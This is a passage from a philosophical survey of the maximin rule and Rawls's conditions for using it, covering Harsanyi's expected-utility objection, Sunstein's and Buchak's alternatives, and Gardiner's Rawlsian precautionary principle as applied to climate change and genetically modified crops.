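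Gustafsson gives an example in which society must choose between two arrangements for Alice and Bob, who might also stand for two halves of the population:

| | Fair coin lands heads | Fair coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Arrangement A | Alice 5, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 5 |
| Arrangement B | Alice 2, Bob 2 | Alice 2, Bob 2 |

The worse-off person always has 1 under A and 2 under B, so a society that applies the difference principle to the results of the toss must choose B. Yet A gives Alice and Bob each an expected well-being of 3, compared with 2 under B. Gustafsson concludes that the parties would reject this version of the difference principle even if they had no idea whether they would turn out to be Alice or Bob.

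The example also helps show why Rawls insisted in 1974 that maximin as a standard of fair distribution differs from maximin as a rule of choice. The standard compares people's positions within a society, and someone can apply it to Alice and Bob even though the odds are known. The rule compares the ways an option might turn out for a chooser. Rawls's first condition gives Alice no reason to follow the rule here, because she knows the coin is fair. In the 1974 paper he offered reasons for the standard that he called "completely independent from this rule".

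Daskal (2015) notes in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity* that Rawls later admitted he had helped create the impression that he derived the difference principle from the maximin rule, so readers had some excuse for confusing the two. The distinction also matters outside the theory of justice. A person can accept that society should give priority to its worst-off members without accepting that anyone should choose between options by comparing their worst outcomes, and vice versa.

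### How Rawls later changed the conditions

Rawls revised the argument in *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), which Daskal treats as the corrected version of Rawls's view. The first condition is now that the parties have "no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities" of the social circumstances that affect people's fundamental interests. The second is that the guaranteed minimum is quite satisfactory, and the third is that the worst outcomes of all the other options fall well below that minimum. Rawls also said when each condition holds fully. The first does when the concept of probability does not even apply.

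None of the three conditions has to hold fully. Rawls thought it was enough for the third to hold fully, provided that the minimum is reasonably satisfactory and the first condition holds at least in part. In the comparison with average utility, he gave the first condition only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two. To avoid difficult disputes about the nature of probability, he stipulated that a well-founded belief about probabilities must rest on some established facts or well-supported beliefs, and claimed that the parties lack the facts they would need. They know that their society has the resources for democracy, for example, but not whether it has the political will. More societies in history have been aristocracies and dictatorships than democracies, but Rawls doubted that even this would show which kind was more likely.

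Rawls also narrowed what the argument was meant to prove, now saying that it supports the equal basic liberties but gives little support to the difference principle. He did not use maximin when he compared his principles with a mixed view that keeps the liberties, sets a social minimum and otherwise maximises average utility. Daskal points out that by this stage Rawls regarded the rule as inessential even to the argument for the liberties. Daskal recommends leaving it out because it has caused so much confusion.

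In 1971, Rawls's second condition was that the chooser cares little about further gains. By 2001, it was that what the chooser already has is satisfactory. Daskal separates these two ideas. Someone with a comfortable job, for example, may have a perfectly satisfactory minimum and still care a great deal about a chance to become a concert pianist. A satisfactory present life isn't enough to show that a person should pass up such a chance. They must also have little to gain, or be risking something so important that the gain can't make up for it. Daskal argues that Rawls moved between these two arguments, and that only the first needed the claim that the gains are small.

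Critics have complained that Rawls never said precisely how high the satisfactory minimum should be. Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, answers that the parties want to be sure of living under acceptable principles, and above all of keeping their basic liberties. In his view the minimum is not a level of primary goods, Rawls's term for things like income and opportunities that people need whatever their aims, and the difference principle does not supply it. This fits Rawls's 1971 description of his principles as "an adequate minimum conception of justice".

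Kaufman's reading makes the second condition more plausible in the original position. It is hard to believe that people would stop caring about money once they reached a certain income, but easier to believe that they would refuse to risk their freedom of religion for more money. But this reading also makes the condition harder to apply elsewhere. A government deciding whether to allow a new chemical can't take a satisfactory minimum from a theory of justice, so it has to show that life without the chemical would be acceptable, and that the benefits of allowing it would be too small or of the wrong kind to justify the risk.

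### Is the first condition a likelihood judgment?

Choosers must examine their evidence to decide whether they have a reliable basis for estimating probabilities. Suppose a stranger has filled an urn with red and black balls in unknown proportions. A person about to draw a ball can see that they have no basis for estimating the chance of red. They need not think red likely or unlikely, or more likely than black. They must think red is possible, but they already needed that judgment to list the outcomes. In this case, the first condition requires no likelihood judgment that maximin did not already require. Someone who fully meets the condition can't have good grounds for any stronger likelihood judgment about the ball's colour.

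This person has no reason to think red likelier than black or black likelier than red, so the principle of insufficient reason assigns each a probability of one half. Harsanyi accepts this inference from ignorance to equal probability, while Rawls rejects it. Someone who rejects it can admit to having no evidence about the colour without assigning a probability to either one.

Calling an estimate "unreliable" can mean judging that it will probably turn out wrong, and people sometimes judge this from past errors. They may find, for instance, that an expert's forecasts of river levels were usually very inaccurate. But this record concerns the size of the expert's errors. If the errors went in both directions, it doesn't show whether the next flood will be higher or lower than the forecast. Other estimates can be judged unreliable without any record of errors, as when a passer-by guesses what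 is in the urn without ever having seen inside it.

Someone who holds that all probabilities are degrees of belief will object that a person can always assign a probability to an outcome. Rawls agreed that people should use their hunches and common sense systematically when they can, and thought supporters of this view had "a strong case" on that point. But he denied that a probability with no facts behind it could justify a decision as important as the parties' choice. That is a claim about what people should rely on when they decide, and someone can accept it without any view of how likely the outcomes are.

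The condition is harder to apply when the evidence is merely poor. Rawls spoke in 1971 of "discounting" estimates, which suggests a matter of degree, and in 2001 he asked only that the condition hold in part. For example, a family might be thinking of buying a cheap house below an old dam. Engineers tell them that the chance of the dam failing while they live there is somewhere between 1% and 40%. It is hard to say whether that estimate is a reliable basis for a decision.

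Whether the family's evidence is too poor to guide their decision depends on the break-even probability, as it did for the New Yorker. If the break-even probability is 0.4% because the house is only slightly cheaper than others, or 60% because it is a great bargain, the engineers' estimate is enough to settle the matter. The estimate is too vague only when the break-even probability falls inside its range, at 10% for example. So the family must compare the range with the break-even probability to find out whether their evidence is too poor, and the range is itself a judgment that the chance of failure lies above one level and below another.

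Rawls's parties avoid this step because the veil of ignorance leaves them without even a range. The family could avoid it only by ignoring the engineers' estimate, and Rawls gave no reason to discard even a rough estimate that rests on knowledge of particular facts. If the family applies the weaker form of his first condition to this decision, they rely on a likelihood judgment of the third grade, that a probability exceeds some level.

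## When Rawls's conditions hold, does maximin add anything to expected utility?

Harsanyi agreed that maximin sometimes leads to reasonable decisions, but he thought this happens only where it is "essentially equivalent" to maximising expected utility, meaning that the options it selects have the highest or nearly the highest expected utility. Where the two rules recommend options with very different consequences, he held that expected utility always gives the sensible advice. In a postscript he similarly charged that Rawls's theory of justice often does much worse than utilitarianism and "never does any better". If he was right, Rawls's conditions pick out the decisions in which following maximin does no harm, and someone who can already maximise expected utility does not need maximin.

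### Small gains and grave losses

The break-even formula from the Chicago example, g/(g + L), offers a way to check this. Here g is what the chooser gains if the gamble goes well, and L is what they lose if it goes badly. The result depends only on the ratio between the two:

| Gain as a fraction of the loss (g/L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1/10 | about 9% |
| 1/1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 1/1,000,000 | about 0.0001% |

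Rawls's second condition keeps g small and his third makes L large, so they lower the break-even probability. In the last row, expected utility favours the safe option for anyone who thinks the chance of disaster is above one in a million. A person who cannot tell whether the chance is 1% or 30% may still be quite sure that it is above one in a million. Maximin and expected utility then agree, as Harsanyi claimed, and the chooser needs only a very modest judgment of likelihood.

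They still need one, because a disaster that is known to be possible can have a chance below one in a million. The threshold falls to zero only if g is zero. The safe option is then at least as good whatever happens, so nobody needs a special rule to choose it.

However, Harsanyi's "very nearly" covers more cases than the table suggests. Suppose the chance of disaster is really one in a billion and the chooser plays safe anyway. By the standard of expected utility, they have made a mistake, but a small one. The risky option's advantage is (1 − p)g − pL, which is at most g for any probability p. So a chooser who knows that g is trivial also knows, without any view about how likely the disaster is, that following maximin sacrifices almost no expected utility. Gambling when disaster is likely could reduce their expected utility by nearly L.

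This supports Harsanyi's claim, but it also gives maximin a practical use. Someone who maximises expected utility has to judge whether the chance of disaster is above or below the break-even probability. Under Rawls's conditions, someone who follows maximin can skip that step and lose almost nothing. Harsanyi himself recommended a similar shortcut for designing taxes and income distribution, where using maximin as an approximation lets economists avoid detailed comparisons between different people's utilities.

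The saving disappears if small costs add up. Sunstein imagines a society that faces ten, twenty or even a thousand potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards, some extremely bad, with known probabilities of between 1% and 90%. The society can remove any one hazard at a high but bearable cost. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on a single catastrophe of unknown probability and have nothing left to prevent a harm with a 90% chance of happening. A chooser who says that the gains forgone are small should therefore count the cost of guarding against every hazard of the same kind.

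### The charge of triviality

Sunstein also objects that the case for maximin risks being trivial. If people can avoid a potentially catastrophic risk by paying $1, they might as well pay, and they don't need a theory of choice under uncertainty to see that.

He cites the economist David Kelsey here, but Kelsey was answering a different criticism, that maximin gives up large gains for small improvements in the worst outcome. In *Choice under Partial Uncertainty* (1993), Kelsey replied that "large" and "small" mean nothing if the chooser can only rank outcomes. The paper studied people who think some states likelier than others but have no probabilities for them. Such people can use three main kinds of rule, comparing options by their worst outcomes, by their best outcomes, or by their outcomes in the state they consider likeliest.

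Rawls can't use that reply. His second condition says that further gains matter little to the chooser and his third says that the losses are grave, and a ranking alone can't express either. Anyone with a ranking can follow maximin, but they need to know roughly how far apart the outcomes are to tell whether Rawls would recommend it.

Sunstein points out that real disputes rarely resemble the $1 case. Eliminating the worst outcome of a pandemic might require people to stay at home day after day. Strict rules on genetically modified food might deprive people of cheap nutrition they badly need. When precaution requires sacrifices this large, Rawls's second condition fails. Defenders of maximin therefore seem to face a dilemma, because the rule is superfluous if precaution requires little sacrifice, and Rawls's argument doesn't support the rule if it requires a lot.

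Rawls would answer that the conditions hold by degrees. Many precautions cost more than $1 but much less than a nation's economy. For these cases, Sunstein proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what the chooser loses by following maximin. In his example, one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, and another has a best outcome of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. If the numbers are utilities, and the same event decides whether either option turns out well, g is 5 and L is 1. The break-even probability is then about 83%, which makes maximin look far too cautious. But if the step from −5 to −6 is the difference between life and death, it should count for much more than one unit. Valuing it at 500 lowers the break-even probability to about 1%.

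In another of his examples, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. Maximin recommends the ban, but in money terms the ban would have the higher expected value only if the chance of the bad outcome were above 99.5%.

Sunstein describes this as a crude form of cost–benefit analysis that people can carry out without reliable probabilities. He concedes that it fails when they can't say how much worse one outcome is than another, as may happen when comparing deaths in a pandemic with the expense of preventing it. They must also decide how much larger the possible loss must be than the gain forgone to justify precautions. A regulator who takes precautions whenever the loss is at least a hundred times the gain will make the same choices as someone who puts the chance of every disaster at one in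 101, though the regulator need not believe that figure or any other. The policy would be a poor one if the regulator had good evidence that a particular disaster had a one in a million chance, so it is attractive only where such evidence is missing.

Sunstein finds indirect support for this kind of compromise in experiments by the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. Most participants rejected both average utility and Rawls's difference principle, and preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a decent minimum. The support is very indirect, because the participants were choosing how to distribute goods and may not have been thinking about unknown risks. A floor also differs from maximin, because an option's other outcomes count once it clears the floor.

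### Sunstein's four circumstances

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) had already asked when regulators should try to eliminate the worst of the worst cases. He thought they generally shouldn't, because maximin is likely to reduce well-being, but he found it attractive in four circumstances.

| Circumstance | Does it mention probability? |
|---|---|
| The worst cases are very bad and not improbable | Yes |
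| The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may still make sense in terms of expected value | Yes |
| Regulators face Knightian uncertainty | Only to say that they cannot assign one |
| The probability distribution has a "fat tail" | Yes |

In the first two circumstances, ordinary cost–benefit analysis may already recommend the precaution, so they are examples of the agreement Harsanyi described. Fat tails are similar. *Maximin* describes them as distributions in which very bad outcomes are more probable than usual, and Sunstein has also defined them as distributions in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Under either definition, regulators have to compare likelihoods to identify a fat tail, and once they have, they can include the extra danger in an expected-utility calculation.

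Knightian uncertainty offers the only reason to follow maximin that doesn't depend on judging how likely the worst case is. Even under such uncertainty, Sunstein sees a difficulty when precaution is very expensive or means giving up very large gains. He warns about "miracles", extraordinarily high payoffs of low or unknown probability from a new technology. If a possible disaster counts when its probability is unknown, a possible miracle seems to count too. Rawls's second condition excludes the miracle only for people who wouldn't much care about it, and a cure for most cancers, for example, would be hard to dismiss that way.

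### A range of 1% to 5%

Regulators who cannot assign a single probability may still be able to give a range. Sunstein calls this *bounded uncertainty*. A range of 1.99% to 2% is practically a known risk, while a range of 1% to 99% is close to pure Knightian uncertainty.

Suppose officials put the chance of a disaster at between 1% and 5% and can say nothing more. The loss would be 1,000 units of utility. The next table shows the gamble's expected utility minus the safe option's at each end of that range.

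| Gain if all goes well | Break-even probability | Gamble's advantage at 1% | Gamble's advantage at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | −9 | −49 |
| 31 | 3% | +21 | −21 |
| 111 | 10% | +100 | +55 |

As with the house below the dam, a rough estimate of the probability is enough to decide when the break-even probability lies outside the estimated range. With a gain of 1, maximin and expected utility both favour the safe option, so the officials don't need maximin to decide. With a gain of 111, maximin would still select the safe option, but Rawls's argument gives them no reason to apply it. Expected utility leaves the choice open only when the gain is 31.

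Decision-makers who have only a range of probabilities might try to get a single figure by assigning a probability to each value in the range, which Sunstein suggests regulators can sometimes do. If they think every value from 1% to 5% is equally likely, their overall probability of disaster is 3%, and they are back to maximising expected utility. But someone who rejects using the principle of insufficient reason to set the probability of disaster will probably also reject using it to weight these values.

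So maximin could add something to expected utility in this middle row, but ambiguity aversion, a less drastic rule, would lead the officials to the same decision. They would treat the chance of disaster as 5%, the least favourable figure in their range, and play safe. Unlike maximin, this rule also lets them take the gamble when the gain is 111. Maximin would have them ignore their range and choose as if they knew only that a disaster was possible.

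Rawls's conditions are also in tension. Maximin makes a difference only if the officials' range of probabilities extends below the break-even probability. The break-even probability falls as the gain gets smaller and the loss graver, so their range has to extend lower. If the loss is a million times the gain, expected utility favours precaution at every probability from 1% to 99%. Maximin is needed only if the officials cannot say whether the chance is above one in a million. Sunstein thinks regulators seldom face pure Knightian uncertainty, though he insists that it does occur, for example with new technologies or early in a pandemic.

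### Imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk

The officials in the middle row might play safe because they can't settle on a probability, or because the possible loss is so grave that they wouldn't take the gamble even at a known probability of 2%. Buchak treats the first reason, ambiguity aversion, and the second, which she calls risk avoidance, as separate foundations for worst-case reasoning.

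New evidence would separate these two reasons for playing safe. Suppose research establishes that the chance of disaster is exactly 2%, which is below the break-even probability of 3%. Officials who played safe only because the probability was imprecise should now take the gamble, but those who dislike risk itself may still refuse.

Buchak thinks risk avoidance is the better foundation for both the difference principle and the precautionary principle, because it correctly identifies the ethical facts that should matter to their defenders. That seems right about someone who favored precaution because the disaster would be terrible, and who would not expect a more exact probability to remove that reason. But the research has also ruled out a 5% chance, which is a good reason to worry less.

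In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) illustrates risk avoidance with a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer 1, and failure at either 0.

| | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected utility | Value with squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Music school | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

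Expected utility narrowly favours music school. If a risk-avoidant person squares the probabilities, as in Buchak's start-up example, the one in ten chance of a musical career gets a weight of one in a hundred. Law school then ranks well above music school, and would still rank higher if musical success were worth 90. A risk-inclined person might use the square root, which gives music school a value of about 3.2.

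Maximin can't decide between music school and law school, because failure is the worst outcome of each and is equally bad in both. It ignores the fact that the chance of failure is 90% at music school and 1% at law school. The weighted rule takes account of that difference and also of large gains, so a sufficiently wonderful career in music would justify the risk.

Buchak considers many attitudes to risk reasonable, but not all. With these values, it would be too cautious to choose law given a 98% chance of success in music, and too reckless to choose music given a one-in-a-thousand chance. She adds that attitudes to risk matter most when people make a choice only once and the outcomes are far apart. Two people might disagree about whether to take $4 or toss a coin for $10. If they can repeat the choice hundreds of times, both should toss the coin, since they will almost certainly average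 close to $5 a toss.

Squaring roughly halves the officials' break-even probability. With a gain of 31 and a loss of 1,000, an official who squares probabilities should refuse the gamble if the chance of disaster is above about 1.5%, rather than 3%. This explains how a person can reasonably be more cautious than expected utility recommends, even when they know that the chance is 2%. They still have to judge likelihood, because they need to know which side of 1.5% the chance falls on. More extreme aversion to risk lowers the threshold further, but the threshold reaches zero only at the limit, where the rule becomes maximin.

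If Buchak is right about the better foundation, Rawls's first condition matters less than it first appeared. A risk-avoidant person can have good reason to play safe even when they know the probabilities exactly. But the weighted rule requires probabilities, so someone who has none cannot use it.

### Class sizes behind the veil

Buchak's rule needs probabilities, which causes trouble when she applies it to the original position. She gives the parties Harsanyi's equal chance of being anyone, and the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable, since she thinks people should be cautious when they impose risks on others. She argues that they would choose a principle between Harsanyi's and Rawls's, one that counts everyone's well-being but gives more weight to that of the worse off.

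To apply the rule, the parties have to know how many people would end up in each social class. Suppose a society's lower class has a well-being of 2, its middle class 5 and its upper class 10. If the lower class makes up 20% of the population, the middle class 20% and the upper class 60%, someone who squares probabilities values the society at 2 + (0.64 × 3) + (0.36 × 5), or about 5.7. If the lower class makes up 60% and the others 20% each, that person values it at only about 2.7. Under maximin, its value is 2 in both cases.

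Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, doubts that the parties could ever have this information. To predict the classes that would form under average utilitarianism, they would need to know what wages would attract enough firefighters, doctors and teachers. That depends on how much each person values leisure, how they feel about what their neighbours earn, and whether labour markets settle as expected. Weithman admits he can't prove such facts are unknowable, but he thinks they are too detailed and changeable for the parties to know. Parties who follow maximin need only consider how the worst off would fare under each principle.

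Buchak had anticipated this kind of objection. She asked what would follow if social scientists discovered, for example, that a certain arrangement always puts 60% of people in the upper class. Knowing this would not tempt anyone to favour themselves, since they still wouldn't know their own class. She concluded that impartiality gives Rawls no reason to keep the information from the parties.

Weithman accepts that the information would not bias the parties, but replies that any such law would hold only under particular economic, cultural and technological conditions, whereas the parties are choosing fundamental principles for a society's basic institutions. In his view, that task requires the original position to reflect moral ideals more demanding than impartiality, and those ideals rule the information out. He does not criticize the risk-weighted rule itself, and he allows that Buchak's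 approach may suit other questions about distribution.

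## What is Gardiner's Rawlsian precautionary principle, and why does it consider only realistic outcomes?

Rawls developed his conditions for a hypothetical choice between principles of justice. The precautionary principle appeared in several treaties and had many critics by the time Gardiner applied these conditions to it. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) reported the critics' complaint that the principle is "vacuous, extreme, and irrational", and argued that Rawls's conditions could help to answer it.

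The precautionary principle looks vacuous in some versions and extreme in others. The United Nations' 1992 Rio Declaration says governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Hardly anyone would object to that. A European conference on the seas went much further in 1994, declaring that if an activity's worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about its safety is sufficient to stop it. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, argues that weak versions like Rio's only require proper cost–benefit analysis, while strong versions contradict themselves.

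### Manson's objection

The philosopher Neil Manson set out the contradiction in 2002. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a standard of knowledge about whether an activity causes it, and a remedy. In what he called the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic and the standard of knowledge is the lowest possible, requiring only that, for all anyone knows, the activity could lead to the catastrophe.

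Manson's example was American climate policy under the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that required rich countries to limit their emissions. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Carbon emissions might cause an environmental catastrophe, so the United States must cut them.
2. Deep cuts would force ordinary Americans to change how they live.
3. These changes might cause a global depression and then chaos, and a dictatorship might replace American democracy.
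4. That would also be a catastrophe, so the United States must not cut emissions.

Nobody has to think the story in step 3 is probable, because the principle requires only that it could happen. Someone can invent a similar story about any precaution, so the principle will always forbid the remedy it recommends.

Manson compared this to a well-known objection to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. His critics replied that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to protect themselves, so the bare possibility of eternal suffering counts as much against belief as against unbelief.

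Clarke suggests that people who rely on strong versions of the principle seldom notice the problem because they apply it to the activity that worries them and not to the remedy, and because they tend to judge risks by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has been reading about floods may not think about economic depressions.

### Comparing options and excluding fantasies

In a 2006 article, *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner proposed that decision-makers take the precautions maximin selects when Rawls's three conditions on probabilities, gains and losses hold. He added the requirement that the outcomes they are considering be realistic, and called the result the Rawlsian core precautionary principle. He thought that in such a situation, other things being equal, someone who ran the risk, rather than someone who took precautions, might well seem "foolhardy and thereby extreme".

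Clarke accepts that this version avoids the contradiction, because maximin compares the options with one another. It may give cutting emissions and not cutting them the same rank, but it can't forbid both.

Comparison is not enough to rescue the principle, though, because ties would be everywhere. Suppose the options in Manson's example have these worst outcomes:

| | Worst outcome anyone can imagine | Worst realistic outcome |
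|---|---|---|
| Keep emitting | climate change ends civilisation | climate change ends civilisation |
| Cut emissions | a depression leads to a war that ends civilisation | energy is expensive and growth is slow |

In the middle column the worst outcomes are equally bad, so maximin favours neither option. Rawls's argument for using maximin also fails, because neither option guarantees an acceptable minimum. If unrealistic outcomes counted, the principle would never apply, because any policy can be imagined to lead to the end of civilisation. When Gardiner excludes these outcomes, cutting emissions has an acceptable worst case and maximin can select it.

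The right-hand column depends on judging that climate change could realistically end civilisation and that a war caused by emissions cuts could not. Someone who thinks both are realistic gets a tie again. The answer to Manson also works only if people apply the same standard to both options. If a regulator counts any conceivable harm from a new chemical but demands solid evidence of harm from banning it, the contradiction is still there, only hidden.

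Gardiner said little about what makes an outcome realistic. He required that outcomes be "in some appropriate sense 'realistic'" and gave the example of considering only credible threats. According to Clarke, he admitted that he had made little progress in finding a principled way to separate realistic outcomes from unrealistic ones. He did not say how much evidence makes a threat credible, or whether a threat can be credible if everyone agrees that it is extremely improbable.

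The standard for counting an outcome as realistic can also be too high. Turner and Hartzell had described this danger for precautionary principles in general, calling it the "threshold problem". If regulators must have strong evidence before they count something as a threat, they cannot use the principle where the science is uncertain, which is where they need it. The problem is worse for Gardiner's version, because evidence good enough to yield a reliable probability would show that the threat is realistic but would also break Rawls's condition that no reliable probability is available. So a realistic outcome has to be more than conceivable, while its probability remains unknown or at least very insecure.

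### Climate change, condition by condition

Gardiner applied the principle mainly to climate change. In 2004 he wrote that for gradual warming, either significant damage is highly probable or nobody knows how probable it is. For abrupt changes, such as a shutdown of the ocean circulation that supports the Gulf Stream, he wrote that the probabilities are unknown. In 2006 he added that the climate system is so complex that the size, distribution and timing of the costs are all uncertain.

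Gardiner's "either … or" covers two different situations. If people know that serious damage is highly probable, expected utility can justify cutting emissions without maximin.

On unacceptable outcomes, Gardiner held that the costs are "likely to be high, and may possibly be catastrophic". "Likely to be high" is a judgment about probability, but maximin requires only the weaker claim that catastrophe is possible, provided that the possibility is realistic.

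On gains, Gardiner cited an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. The economist Thomas Schelling had written that nobody would notice if a climate programme permanently lowered American output by that much. Even Bjørn Lomborg, who opposed large cuts, agreed that the cost would not send anyone "to the poorhouse". Gardiner concluded that people could be said to care little about the gains they would give up, "at least relative to the possibly catastrophic costs".

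That qualification changes Rawls's condition, because Rawls's chooser cares little about further gains, whereas Gardiner's may care about them quite a lot, but less than about the possible loss. As a rough example, suppose a catastrophe would destroy half of world production, cuts costing 2% of production would certainly prevent it, and each percentage point matters equally. The break-even probability is then 2/50, or 4%. Somebody who could not tell whether the chance of catastrophe was above 4% could not use expected utility to decide, and maximin would favour the cuts. But if the catastrophe was never going to happen, they would be giving up something worth having.

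Sunstein finds it implausible that governments should care very little about the cost. He argues that following maximin on climate change would require so much spending that energy prices, unemployment and poverty would probably rise sharply. He and Gardiner are partly discussing different policies, because the 2% is the estimated cost of stabilising emissions, while Sunstein means the cost of eliminating the worst case.

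This difference causes a problem for Gardiner that is unrelated to money. He noted that past emissions already commit the world to some warming. If a catastrophe remains a realistic possibility even after large cuts, then cutting and not cutting have the same worst outcome, and maximin favours neither. Cuts would still make the catastrophe less likely, which is a very good reason to make them, but someone following maximin cannot use that reason. To get the result he wants, Gardiner has to say that the catastrophe is realistic if emissions continue and unrealistic, or at least much less severe, if they fall.

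### Genetically modified crops

Gardiner thought a reasonable case could also be made for applying his principle to genetically modified crops. At the time, people worried that maize engineered to resist insects might harm monarch butterflies, or that modified salmon might escape from fish farms. Turner and Hartzell observed that it was hard to estimate how likely or how severe such harms would be. The difficulty of estimating likelihood fits the condition about probabilities. It is less clear that the outcomes were unacceptable in Rawls's sense, since losing butterflies, though sad, is not obviously a disaster that "one can hardly accept". A general ecological collapse, which some opponents feared, would be bad enough, but they had to show that it was realistic.

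Clarke's objection concerns the gains. Supporters of the crops hoped they would give the whole world a secure food supply, which nobody considers a trivial benefit. Gardiner had anticipated this objection. Opponents usually argued that the crops were unlikely to end hunger, or that the world could end hunger without them, and he took both to be arguments that the gains were small. Clarke finds this reading highly implausible. He thinks opponents argued so hard about food security because they cared deeply about it.

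Gardiner has a good reply if the world can feed itself without modified crops. Rawls's condition concerns gains above the guaranteed minimum, and growing the crops would then add little to that minimum, however much everyone cares about food.

The argument that the crops were unlikely to end hunger is harder to fit into Gardiner's principle. Ending hunger would be an enormous gain, and treating it as small requires discounting it for being improbable, which maximin was supposed to avoid. If opponents of the crops may discount a benefit for this reason, supporters can ask to discount an ecological collapse too. Gardiner would be most consistent if he applied his realism requirement to benefits as well, and left out the end of hunger if there is no credible way for the crops to bring it about.

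Sunstein now considers the example badly out of date, along with Elster's application of maximin to nuclear power. He takes this as a warning about particular applications, not a refutation of the general idea. Gardiner could agree, since a threat that is credible on the evidence of one decade may not be credible a decade later. But a society that has banned a technology in the meantime has lost its benefits, and may also have missed the chance to learn from using it. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* has since applied the principle to a newer technology. The paper requires "a plausible threat of significant harm", which combines Gardiner's requirements about realism and severity, and seems to set a lower bar for severity.

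### Shue and the risks to future people

The philosopher Henry Shue reached a similar position on climate change. *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action* (Shue 2015) argues that people must act promptly and vigorously if the possible losses are massive, the cost of preventing them is not excessive, and their likelihood passes a threshold. This threshold is qualitative and requires scientists to understand the mechanism that would cause the losses and to observe that the conditions for it are building up. Shue calls this his "anti-paranoia requirement", and it serves the same purpose as Gardiner's word "realistic".

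Unlike Gardiner, he does not require that the probabilities be unknown. Once a danger has passed the threshold, he thinks people should ignore further questions about its probability unless they find compelling evidence that it is low. He stresses that an unknown probability may well be large. People should therefore keep reducing the danger until further reductions would cost too much.

Shue also explains why waiting for better estimates can be a mistake. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, did not consider the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet likely in the 21st century. Research published in 2014 found that the collapse would probably take another 200 to 300 years but was already irreversible. The last opportunity to prevent it had passed before most people realised what was happening.

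In *Mitigation gambles*, published in 2018, Shue compared more ambitious cuts in emissions with less ambitious ones. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, show how closely his argument follows Rawls's:

| Rawls's original position | Shue's climate policy |
|---|---|
| The parties do not know how likely they are to end up in the worst position. | Nobody knows how likely delay is to cause a catastrophe. |
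| The worst position under Rawls's principles is acceptable. | Present people can bear the cost of ambitious cuts. |
| The worst position under average utility may be intolerable. | Less ambitious cuts may lead to the end of civilisation. |
| The parties must live with their choice. | The damage may be irreversible. |

The main difference is who bears the risk. Rawls's parties choose for themselves, while in Shue's case present people would enjoy the relatively minor savings from weaker cuts and future people would suffer the losses. Shue's argument therefore depends on morality as well as prudence. A selfish person alive today might care a lot about cheap petrol and not at all about the 23rd century, so Rawls's condition about gains would not hold for that person. Shue has to say that the savings are too small to justify endangering others, however much present people value them. This claim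 is easier to defend than one about what people want, and it does not need maximin as a rule of self-interested choice.

### When the precaution is dangerous too

Steigleder and colleagues accept that climate change could realistically end civilisation. They object that Rawls's parties can choose a clearly defined option that is sure to be acceptable, but climate policymakers cannot. They argue that nobody knows in enough detail what a working global energy system without carbon emissions would look like, or how to build one in time. Electricity is only part of the problem. They cite estimates that generating it accounts for 27% of annual greenhouse gas emissions, and making materials such as steel, cement, plastics and ammonia for 31%. Much of the world's food depends on fertiliser made from ammonia.

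They are especially worried about poor countries. They cite figures showing that fossil fuels provide 500 to 10,000 watts per square metre, compared with 5 to 20 for solar power and 1 or 2 for wind, so it is much harder to supply a large city from renewables. For a single poor country, burning coal may be the safest way to develop and to protect its people from a warmer climate. If every poor country did this, the result would be catastrophic. But if rich countries press for rapid cuts that hold back development, billions of people may remain in poverty. Also, no single agent makes the choice, and a government that imposes unpopular cuts may lose power to one that reverses them.

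Manson's objection is more serious here because prolonged energy poverty is a realistic consequence of cutting emissions. Gardiner could exclude Manson's own example, a dictatorship, as unrealistic.

Gardiner could reply that none of this counts against his principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his view that disputes about precautions against climate change are about whether the principle's conditions hold. If rapid emissions cuts would be ruinous, the chooser has no acceptable guaranteed minimum, and the principle does not apply. Shue could add that he never supposed there were only two policies. Governments can cut emissions by different amounts, and he has long argued that they must not make the poor pay for the cuts. The objection is also largely about technology, so cheaper clean energy would weaken it.

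Maximin favours rapid cuts even if they would cause lasting poverty, because extinction is worse. But Rawls's argument also needs the cautious option to be good enough, and a government choosing between extinction and mass poverty has no such option. It has to weigh the dangers, as Steigleder and colleagues recommend, so it needs some idea of how likely each one is. They think people often know more than Shue allows. For example, if the East Antarctic ice sheet would take several hundred years to melt, there may be time to respond.

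### Is this the core of precaution?

Even if the principle is sound, it may apply too rarely to be very useful. Clarke thinks it covers far fewer cases than people have in mind when they appeal to precaution, mainly because they usually care about the gains they would forgo. Gardiner can answer that the broader versions are the ones critics found extreme. He was trying to identify cases in which precaution is clearly reasonable, and there may well be fewer of these than campaigners suppose.

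Another way to answer Clarke is to interpret the condition about gains more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Jonathan Aldred's proposal that the condition means some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. A person could then care deeply about food security and still refuse to risk an ecological collapse for it. This reading would extend the principle to many more cases, but it would not settle the dispute over modified crops if mass hunger is also an outcome that no gain could outweigh.

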